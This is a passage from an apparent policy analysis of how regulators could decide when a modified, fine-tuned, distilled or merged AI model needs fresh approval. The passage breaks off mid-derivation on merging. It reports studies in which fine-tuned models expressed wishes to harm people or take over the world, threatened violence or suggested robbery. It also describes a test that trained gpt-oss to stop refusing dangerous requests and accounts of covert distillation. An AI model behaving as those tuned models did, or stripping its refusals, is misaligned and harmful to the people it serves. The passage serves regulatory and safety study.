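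An approval rule that applied to any CAPA score below 0.5 would cover the first pair and miss the second. A rule that applied to any L1 distance of 1 or more would do the reverse. The measures differ because CAPA depends on whether the models choose the same answers, while a profile depends on the difficulty of the tasks each model can handle.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles for general-purpose models. They argue that comparing individual answers would require either a narrow set of questions, which would reveal little about overall behaviour, or an impractically large one. CAPA suits a regulator that wants to detect changes in one field. For an approval rule, the second pair in the example matters more, since only the newer model in that pair has become more capable. Neither method reliably detects a change in what a model is inclined to do, such as deceive its users, and the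 researchers leave that problem to later work.

The study sets no threshold for either measure. It leaves this choice to policymakers, and it has no data on how many altered models each threshold would classify as new. The threshold can't be zero, because even an unchanged model may answer the same question differently when asked twice.

Developers can measure behavioural distance, like any test result, only after they have made the new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider whether something known earlier, such as the cost, computation or data used, could predict the distance. They conclude that only experiments can settle this. Researchers would alter several models by different amounts, measure how far the profiles move, and look for the amount of computation that corresponds to the chosen distance.

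The Commission cites no such experiments for its one-third test. A single figure for all modifications may not exist because, as the study notes, removing abilities from a model is much easier than adding them, and some training methods are more efficient than others. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely can also change its behaviour without any training.

### "Substantially modified"

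California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but it doesn't define that phrase or set a numerical threshold. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial enough to require a report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what test they use.

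Lawyers have added little. *California SB 53*, a compliance guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, advises developers to define "substantial modification" in an internal policy. It mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes, but doesn't suggest how much of any of these is substantial. If all fine-tuning counted and Cursor's model were above the compute threshold, Cursor would need a new report every five hours. Another firm, Goodwin, repeats the statutory words without offering a test.

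The wording of SB 53's rule for counting computation implies that ordinary fine-tuning is already a "material" modification. The reporting duty uses the word "substantially" instead, so a court might decide that it requires a larger change. The required contents of the report also suggest which changes might matter. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, so a version that makes the old assessment wrong is a strong candidate for a new report. But every report must also list the model's languages, types of output and intended uses, so a developer that added speech to a text model might need a new report even if the risk of catastrophe had not changed.

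The companies' frameworks don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's sets no numerical test for a substantial modification, and OpenAI's commitment to update reports after a material change in capabilities covers models subject to EU law. In its first framework under SB 53, xAI (2025) said it may publish benchmark results "upon new major releases". Anthropic has proposed a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", so Congress would also face the question of what counts as a substantial modification.

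Large developers have a reason to be vague about when a change requires a new report. Nelson Mullins notes that California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. A broken promise to issue a new report for every 5-point gain on a cybersecurity test would be much easier to detect than a broken promise to use judgement.

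In April 2025, before SB 53 existed, OpenAI made an interim release, GPT-4.1, without a system card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. After safety researchers criticised the decision, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued in May that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3.

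OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its strongest model, but GPT-4.1 was a clear advance in programming over GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on. OpenAI's reason, that it had a stronger model, would not have been enough by itself under SB 53, because the law defines a frontier model by the computation used. If GPT-4.1 had passed the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to argue that the model was neither new nor substantially modified.

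The best-known dispute under SB 53 concerned a company's promised safeguards rather than a missing report. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping to the safety commitments in its own framework for such a high-risk model. OpenAI disputed this. The case shows that compliance can depend heavily on wording the company chose itself. A regulator that wanted to use "substantially modified" as an approval trigger would need to define the term itself, or at least approve each developer's definition.

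### How small changes add up

As GPT-4.1 shows, the choice of baseline can decide whether a change looks large, and it matters even more when a developer makes many changes in a row. Suppose an approval rule applies the one-third test to everyone, including the original developer. A company gets approval for a model, then makes nine successive versions, each adding training computation equal to 30 per cent of the total used for the version before. The ninth version has taken 1.3<sup>9</sup> ≈ 10.6 times as much computation as the approved model.

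The table shows the increase for each version from three different baselines. An increase of more than one-third, shown in bold, would require approval. The fourth column assumes that the authority grants every application.

| Version | Total compute (first model = 1) | Increase over immediate parent | Increase over last approved version | Increase over first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
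| 2 | 1.69 | 30% | **69%** | **69%** |
| 3 | 2.20 | 30% | 30% | **120%** |
| 4 | 2.86 | 30% | **69%** | **186%** |
| 5 | 3.71 | 30% | 30% | **271%** |
| 6 | 4.83 | 30% | **69%** | **383%** |
| 7 | 6.27 | 30% | 30% | **527%** |
| 8 | 8.16 | 30% | **69%** | **716%** |
| 9 | 10.60 | 30% | 30% | **960%** |

None of the nine versions needs approval if each is compared only with the version it was directly developed from. This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to avoid review, because two checkpoints from the same training run can be a few hours apart and will almost always differ only slightly.

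This baseline can also require approval unnecessarily if the rule measures capability instead of compute. Suppose a developer compresses an approved model to run on phones, which makes it less capable, and then retrains the compressed model until it regains the lost capability. The retrained model is much more capable than the compressed one, so the rule could require approval even though the retrained model can do nothing that the approved model couldn't.

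The EU test has a similar weakness when a different company makes each change. If the first model took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and nine companies in turn each added 30 per cent to the running total, the last model would have taken 1.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. But if each company treated the version it received as the "original model", none would have become a provider under the one-third test. The Commission could still decide that one of them had significantly changed the model, because the test is only indicative. It could also count from the first model, but the later companies might not know how much computation the earlier ones had used.

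Measuring from the last approved version requires approval for versions 2, 4, 6 and 8. The model in use can never have more than a third more training compute than one the authority has reviewed. However, the allowed increase grows with the model. After the authority approves version 8, the developer can add 2.7 times the first model's training compute before it has to apply again. The rule can also require approval for a trivial update if it takes the total increase over the threshold.

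Officials may also approve each application because the model differs only moderately from the one in the last application, and never consider how much it has changed in total. To avoid this, the authority could require every application to compare the model with the first one as well, even if that comparison doesn't decide whether the developer must apply.

If change is measured from the first model, version 2 and every later version need approval. Developers can't avoid approval by splitting a large change into small steps, but the baseline soon stops being useful. By version 9, a model updated with one more hour of training is still 960 per cent above the first model, so every bug fix needs approval.

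If the rule measures capability, the first model can also be a misleading baseline. Suppose the authority approves a model that can write working cyberattacks, but only for a few vetted security firms. The developer trains this ability out and gets approval to release the weaker version to the public. A later update restores the ability. The latest version matches the first model, so the measured change is zero, although millions of people can now use it to attack computers. A comparison with the last approved version would detect the restored ability.

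The last approved version is therefore the best general baseline of the three, and some companies already use a similar one. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared a model with the last one that had a full assessment, and OpenAI considers whether capabilities have changed since its last report. California could similarly read "existing frontier model" as the last version with a published transparency report. Otherwise, a developer could release nine modest updates and never tell the public about their combined effect.

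This baseline also makes small improvements easier to measure. Suppose a test of hacking skill can be wrong by 3 points in either direction, and each weekly update raises the model's true score by 1 point. Comparing one week's model with the next can't distinguish the improvement from chance. After ten weeks, the model is 10 points above the last approved version, which is more than test error alone could produce.

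To keep the comparison possible, developers would have to keep the weights of each approved version, along with the settings and tools that the testers used, and run the old version again whenever the tests changed. The authority would need to make sure they did. If it introduced a harder test after the old one became too easy, it could not tell from the new version's score alone how much the model had improved.

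## Fine-tuning by the developer and by others

A short fine-tuning run can change how a model behaves in areas the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Fine-tuning is also common. Businesses tune models for their own work, and people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, trained to stop refusing requests. An authority couldn't review every run, but a compute threshold high enough to exempt most of them would also exempt some that change behaviour a lot.

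### Small runs with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The tuned model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. The flaws in the code therefore can't be the whole explanation.

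The best-known figure for the effect is probably too high. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They tuned one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 neutral sentences three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of the largest model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned,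 but only two of the open models showed the effect in both repeated runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

These runs took very little computation. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment, each fine-tuning run used a single chip. If Schreiber and Goldstein's examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through them came to 5.4 million tokens. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion, and fine-tuning a model pretrained on that much text would take roughly 0.0001 per cent of the original compute. The modifier could do about 340,000 times as much training before reaching the EU's one-third threshold.

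Training on data other than insecure code can also have this effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of these fields, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on data written by people had a weaker effect. It caused broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned, so the synthetic data may overstate the risk from ordinary fine-tuning.

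Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A compute threshold for approval that is low enough to cover the harmful run could therefore also cover the corrective run and nearly every business's fine-tuning.

Researchers can't yet reliably predict the effect of fine-tuning from the data, so a regulator couldn't rely on judging the data instead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing explanations for the effect. One is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character already latent in the model, another is that the model picks up the intent that the data implies, and the third is that the cause lies in the training process itself.

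The length of the fine-tuning run also affects whether a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the open models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. They conclude that modifiers can avoid emergent misalignment through careful training. But a modifier has to test several checkpoints to know when to stop, and early stopping doesn't prevent people who want a harmful model from making one.

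### A developer's worst-case test

Besides emergent misalignment, which concerns a model's inclinations, an approval authority would want to know how much a malicious person could add to the model's capabilities by fine-tuning it. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, based the test on a hypothetical skilled attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on computing time to train it further. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, they trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then tried to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, so it doesn't show what share of the original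 training compute their own runs used.

Refusals fell to nearly zero. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model now answered questions it would have refused before. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's internal biology tests, and about level with o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. Any improvement in cybersecurity was within the margin of error, and neither the tuned model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

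Fine-tuning therefore changed the model's willingness much more than its ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain in cybersecurity partly to the extensive reinforcement learning that gpt-oss had already undergone. A base model without that training may have more room to improve.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the tuned versions did not reach the company's High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the weights. An approval rule could require the same kind of test, so that an authority would judge both the version the developer wants to publish and the most dangerous version that others could plausibly make from it.

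The results of this test can go out of date. The published weights stay the same, but outsiders get better data, tools and training methods, so a model that was safe against the best fine-tuning of August 2025 may not be safe against that of December 2026. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They compared gpt-oss with existing open models to estimate how much danger its release would add, but warn that successive releases could each add a little danger and together reach a dangerous level. An authority would therefore also need an absolute limit on the danger a model may pose.

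### The same training, two legal results

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the legal effect of further training depends on who does it. Suppose a model took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and someone later trains it with another 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 40 per cent of the original. If the original developer does this, the result still counts as the same model, but an unrelated company that did the same training would probably become the provider of a new one, even if the resulting weights were identical.

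The draft guidelines also set a limit for the original developer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reports that a modification by that developer would have produced a distinct model if it took more than about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A developer with a dense model of 400 billion weights would have reached this limit after training on only about 1.3 billion tokens. The final version dropped the limit, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

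This asymmetry makes some sense in EU law, where the question is whether a second company should take on duties that the first already has. It is harder to justify for approval, because a model is equally dangerous whoever trained it. The original developer is also more likely to have the chips, data and expertise for a large improvement. An approval rule should therefore apply the same trigger to the original developer and outside companies, although the authority could require more evidence from an outside company it had never dealt with.

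A single trigger would also remove a way to avoid review. Under the asymmetric rule, a company that wanted to modify a model heavily could ask the original developer to do the training and then argue that no new model existed.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Many companies already have the original developer fine-tune models for them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for closed models. The customer prepares and uploads its data to the developer's servers. The developer fine-tunes the model, keeps the weights, and charges a fee that typically depends on the amount of data.

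The customer decides what the model learns, but the developer runs the training, so it isn't obvious which of them has modified the model. The European Commission says in a footnote to its guidelines that this is to be decided case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of later official answers, likewise reports that duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control.

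If the modifier is whoever controls the weights, then the developer is the modifier and the one-third test never applies, however much training the customer orders. If the customer is the modifier, the test applies to the customer.

The experiments on GPT-4o illustrate how a developer and an outside fine-tuner share control of fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the training data, but they couldn't use early stopping because they had no access to GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints. They could reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A much lower rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost 98 per cent of the task performance.

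The developer is the better choice for an approval rule because it handles every fine-tuning job, can test the tuned model before the customer uses it, and can switch it off later. Its tests would have to cover the tuned model as well as the data, because harmful data can look ordinary. Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones.

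Developers can check whether a model tuned by a customer has started to help with weapons or express a wish to harm people, which are the changes an approval authority would care about most. They could object that they didn't choose the data and can't be experts in every customer's field. A hospital that tunes a model on its own records, for example, is better placed to notice a dangerous medical error, and it could remain responsible for such errors.

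### Responsibility for smaller changes

Most fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold. The Commission's guidelines don't specify who is responsible for such changes, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The firm thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider is responsible, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. It also notes that the guidelines don't settle whether one company's successive modifications count together toward the threshold, and advises companies to keep a running total.

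The original provider may not know about the changes, because the AI Act doesn't require modifiers to report them to it. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports, audit rights and compensation for fines. This can work with a business customer but is difficult with an open model that anyone can download. A licence that restricts modification too much no longer counts as open-source under the Act, so the provider would lose its exemption from some duties. The Commission accepts specific safety terms that limit use in high-risk areas, though.

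California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have been clearer about copies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June 2024, sets out the definitions. The bill applied to any "covered model" that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing to train. A copy of such a model was a "covered model derivative" in any of three cases:

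- nobody had modified it;
- someone had modified it without fine-tuning, for example by connecting it to tools;
- someone had fine-tuned it with no more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Fine-tuning with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more created a new covered model, and whoever did the tuning became its developer. (At exactly 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a copy would have met both definitions.)

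Below that threshold, the original developer kept some responsibility. Before releasing a model, it had to take reasonable steps to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. But the developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, so it did not have to recall weights from other people's computers.

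From 2028, the bill would have required developers to get a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model or derivative. The committee stressed that the bill created no state licensing regime, but the certificate requirement was closer to approval than anything in SB 53, the law California later passed.

For a model that took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, SB 1047's fixed threshold would have been 6 per cent of the original compute, far stricter than the EU's threshold of one third. But neither threshold would apply to the insecure-code experiments. Even if a model with 671 billion weights used all of them for every token, training it on 5.4 million tokens would take about 2.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than a millionth of SB 1047's threshold.

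Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, make the same criticism of the EU test from the point of view of compliance staff. According to them, the Commission's AI Office has acknowledged that the threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but change a model's risks. They suggest that, for now, a cautious company document every modification, even if the law may not require it.

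### Who should answer for a modified open model

One position is that the original developer should answer for what others can foreseeably do with its weights. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss supports part of this view by saying that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. Once the weights are public, an authority would have to find thousands of modifiers, some anonymous or abroad, and malicious ones wouldn't apply for approval.

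Open-source developers can reply that this makes them responsible for what strangers do. They also can't reliably train a model to resist later tampering. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers pretrained four models in different ways, including one on extra material meant to improve its behavior. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. A small developer may also be unable to afford a worst-case test like OpenAI's, though the authority or an outside laboratory could run it instead.

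The opposite position puts responsibility on the modifier, who chose the data and decided to use the result. This is fair when the modifier is a known company that has made a large change. It works badly as the only rule, because the people most likely to do harm are the least likely to identify themselves. It also gives a developer little reason to consider, before publishing the weights, how easily others could misuse them.

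Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose sharing responsibility. A modifier's duties would grow with the extent of the change and with the likelihood and severity of harm. To decide whether a change is substantial, they would combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured attempt to identify new or greater risks. They would also treat a company that substantially modifies a model as its manufacturer under EU product liability law, so the company could be liable for defects.

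The proposal includes joint testing. The original developer tests the base model with standard benchmarks in a general setting, and the modifier tests its version in the setting where people will use it. Someone also keeps a copy of the base model. If the modified version later causes harm, investigators can give the base model the same task. If the base model behaves well, they can reasonably attribute the problem to the modification.

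A modifier that tests a model only for its own intended use could easily miss emergent misalignment. A company that tuned a model to write code would test the code it writes, but the threats appeared in conversations about friendship. The modifier should therefore also repeat the developer's general tests. This need not be expensive, since Schreiber and Goldstein tested each model with only 720 short completions, which another AI model scored. Tests for dangerous skills cost more and can contain sensitive material, so the authority might have to run those itself.

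The developer may also share the blame when the base model passes but a modified version fails. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on the same insecure code, and only two consistently became misaligned. If a modifier chose one of those two, the developer's model was part of the cause. Investigators could check this by tuning another base model on the same data and tuning the original one on harmless data. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, similarly call for control experiments that separate the effect of a particular modification from the general drift that any training can cause.

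Joint testing depends on the cooperation of those who modify the model, so it can't replace a worst-case test before the weights are published. An approval rule could use both. The developer would need approval to publish the weights, based on the most dangerous version that others could plausibly make. A company that later modified them would need its own approval if its version exceeded the abilities the authority had reviewed, or if it failed the general safety tests that the base model had passed. The authority could still use compute to identify the few very large modifications in advance, but it would have to rely on testing to find the small ones.

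## Distillation and merging

Distillation and merging transfer abilities from one or more trained models to another, whereas fine-tuning changes one existing model. Either distillation or merging can produce a capable model with little new computation, so a rule based on compute must specify how much of the computation used to train the earlier models counts towards the new one.

### How a student learns from a teacher

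Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition models, the predecessors of language models. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the big AI companies now routinely use it on their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

In the original method, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model, because its developer doesn't reveal the probabilities, and two models from different families often split text into different tokens. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the method that most researchers use instead. The teacher answers a set of questions and writes out its reasoning.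 The researchers throw away every sample with a wrong final answer and fine-tune the student on the rest. For a question x, with the teacher's reasoning r and answer y, the training reduces

loss = −log P<sub>S</sub>(r, y | x)

where P<sub>S</sub> is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. The student therefore learns to produce the teacher's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

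Those steps can matter a great deal. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the untuned model got 0.76 per cent right. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.43 per cent, while training on the reasoning of three commercial models raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. The untuned model may have scored so low partly because it didn't answer in the format the test expected, so some of the gain may not be new mathematical ability. On MATH, a harder set, the reasoning added much less. The model scored 11 per cent after training on answers alone and 12 to 16 per cent after training on reasoning.

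Students also learned from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from the full text. A company that shows customers only summaries therefore makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

A student model's size limits what it can learn. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how often students could complete a correct line of reasoning when given its opening part. The success rate was 71 per cent for a student with 0.6 billion weights, 85 per cent for one with 1.7 billion, and 92 per cent for one with 4 billion. Nearly all of the improvement came on the harder lines of reasoning, where the rate rose from 48 to 85 per cent.

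The choice of teacher matters too. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared students with 0.6 billion weights. A student of a reasoning model beat the untuned model by 18.7 points at writing summaries, while a student of a non-reasoning teacher of the same size gained almost nothing. A third teacher's student wrote slightly worse summaries than the reasoning model's student but was the best of the students at classifying text. A regulator who knew only each teacher's overall score couldn't have predicted these results.

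In the cases that use the least compute, a student trains on only about 1,000 examples. If it has 30 billion weights and each example is 10,000 tokens long, the training takes 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, about an hour's work for one H100 chip at half its peak speed. But Toner cautions that distillation can't copy an entire model. It replaces or speeds up some stages of a longer training process, and the student's developer still has to do the others.

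### What the European Commission counts

When the European Commission adds up a student model's training compute, it leaves out the teacher's. Otherwise almost every student of a leading model would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier Californian example took 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to pretrain. If that were counted, even a student small enough to run on a phone would have a total of more than seven times the EU threshold.

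The Commission counts the computation that a teacher model uses to generate training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes the computation for samples that the developer discards. If the teacher generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, since the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

Suppose a student model with 30 billion parameters trains on 5 trillion tokens generated by a dense teacher model with 400 billion parameters. By the usual formula, training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Generating the tokens takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, the teacher has to generate ten times as many tokens, which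 takes 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Source of the training data | Training the student (FLOP) | Generating the data (FLOP) | Total that counts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public synthetic data | 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Not counted | 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Private, every sample kept | 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Private, one sample in ten kept | 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.09 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

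Only the last total exceeds 10<sup>25</sup>. The developer would cross the threshold if it kept fewer than about 44 per cent of the samples, and it may not know what share it will keep until it has checked them. It could also cross the threshold while the teacher was still generating samples, before the student's training began. An approval rule based on this count would therefore have to cover large-scale data generation as well as training.

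The boundary between discarded data and failed research is also unclear. The Commission excludes experiments in generating data "that fail and whose results are discarded". Suppose a developer tries ten ways of prompting the teacher, gets 5 trillion tokens from each, and keeps only the best batch. The total is 4.09 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the other nine batches count as discarded data, but 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> if they count as failed experiments, in which case the developer doesn't have to notify anyone.

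A developer that buys its data through another company's API usually doesn't know how many weights the teacher model has. It would have to estimate the number, perhaps from the API's price or speed, and the result could easily fall outside the Commission's 30 per cent margin.

### Whether the count follows the risk

The public and private versions of this student could end up with the same weights and the same dangerous abilities if both developers used the same 5 trillion tokens in the same order, although one total is 45 times the other. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

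Counting private generation still makes some sense. Choosing the best of ten samples produces better training data, so the extra computation increases capability. Without this rule, a developer could also stay below the threshold by moving most of its computation from training to data generation. And if the data is public, refusing one developer permission to train on it would prevent less harm, because others could train a similar student.

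But developers could exploit the exemption, because the guidelines don't specify who must publish the data or how long before training. A developer could apparently put its own 5 trillion tokens online and reduce its total from 4.09 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This would give rivals a valuable dataset, which may be enough to deter most companies, though not one that publishes its models anyway.

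Whether the data is public hardly matters for the kind of distillation that uses the least compute. Even if the teacher in the example had discarded 99 samples for each of the 1,000 that the student learned from, generating them all would have taken under 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A student can gain a great deal from so few examples with no noticeable change in its compute total. An approval authority would learn more by testing the student for the teacher's most dangerous abilities.

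The guidelines are also ambiguous when a developer distils its own model. Under the Commission's broad reading of "model", a small student might count as a later stage of its teacher and inherit the teacher's systemic-risk duties, however little computation its own training took. But the Commission also calculates the student's total computation without counting the teacher's training, which suggests the student can be a separate model. An approval law would need to state which reading applies, since developers make many of their cheaper products this way.

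### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly had a trigger based on which model a new model was derived from, instead of the computation behind its data. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, began as a March 2025 bill that defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing to train, or any model distilled from one. A supporter's post, *NY state has a new frontier model bill*, called the distillation clause the biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of California's SB 1047.

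By the time both houses passed the bill in June, the New York State Senate had amended the clause to cover a distilled model only if its own computing cost more than $5 million. The bill required large developers to have a safety protocol and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it didn't require them to get official approval.

Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, explained the clause in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*. He said that without it, the bill would have missed cases like that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he believed had trained a strong model cheaply on the outputs of OpenAI's o1. But he acknowledged that even with the clause, the bill wouldn't have covered DeepSeek's V3 model, because o1's training had not passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

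Critics thought the clause too broad. The law firm Burgher Gray warned in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that a start-up with $30 million in capital would face the full set of duties after spending $5 million on distillation. But this overlooks the bill's separate condition that a developer must have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, which a company with $30 million could not have done. Bores expected the bill to cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more.

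The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, objected that a covered developer would have to foresee the risks of every smaller model that others distilled from its own. The text partly supported this objection, since it required a developer's protocol to describe how the developer tested whether others could use its model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. But this requirement covered only testing and did not make the developer responsible for every model distilled from its own.

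The wording was also limited to a *smaller* student with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so it excluded a student as large as its teacher. The teacher had to qualify through its own training compute. If a company distilled a frontier model into a second model, and the second into a third, the third was therefore exempt even if it kept most of the original's abilities.

The $5 million minimum applied to the final training run and apparently excluded the cost of generating data. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 30-billion-parameter student in the example would cost about $1 million to train. The clause would therefore not have covered the student, even when its EU total was four times the systemic-risk threshold.

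Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the original provisions and redefined a frontier model by training compute alone, with no distillation clause. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

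Hochul gave a general reason for the changes, objecting that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The distillation clause seems to have disappeared because New York adopted California's definition as a whole, not because anyone had shown that distilled models were safe.

### Who can see distillation happen

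An approval rule based on ancestry works best when a company distils its own model, because the company knows which teacher it used and the authority may already have tested that teacher. When one company distils another's model, the teacher's developer can see the requests for text but not the training that follows. The student's developer knows about both, but has a reason to hide them if it has broken the teacher's terms of service.

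The disputes of 2026 over American models illustrate how hard distillation is to detect. Toner summarises a report in which Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. An ordinary business customer could easily reach the average of about 670 interactions per account. Toner says companies detect such misuse with mixed success, and that stricter measures would probably also block legitimate customers.

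A student's developer can also spread its requests across several companies, so that none of them sees the full volume. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of a proposed federal law from Senator Schiff's office, notes that developers are the first to identify these attacks but that legal uncertainty discourages them from working with competitors. The bill would give them a legal defence for sharing information about the attacks. This might help them discover covert distillation, but usually after the teacher has written the data, so an authority couldn't rely on it to stop the training before it starts.

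### How merging works

The simplest form of merging is a weighted average:

W = λ<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>n</sub>W<sub>n</sub>

Each W<sub>i</sub> is the full set of weights of one parent model, and the proportions λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>n</sub> add up to 1. If a weight is 0.4 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.5. The parents need the same architecture and usually a common ancestor. In two models trained separately from scratch, weights in the same position generally have different functions, and averaging them tends to ruin both.

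Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model, W<sub>0</sub>. One changes its weights by A and the other by B. The equal merge is

½(W<sub>0</sub> + A) + ½(W<sub>0</sub> + B) = W<sub>0</sub> + ½A + ½B

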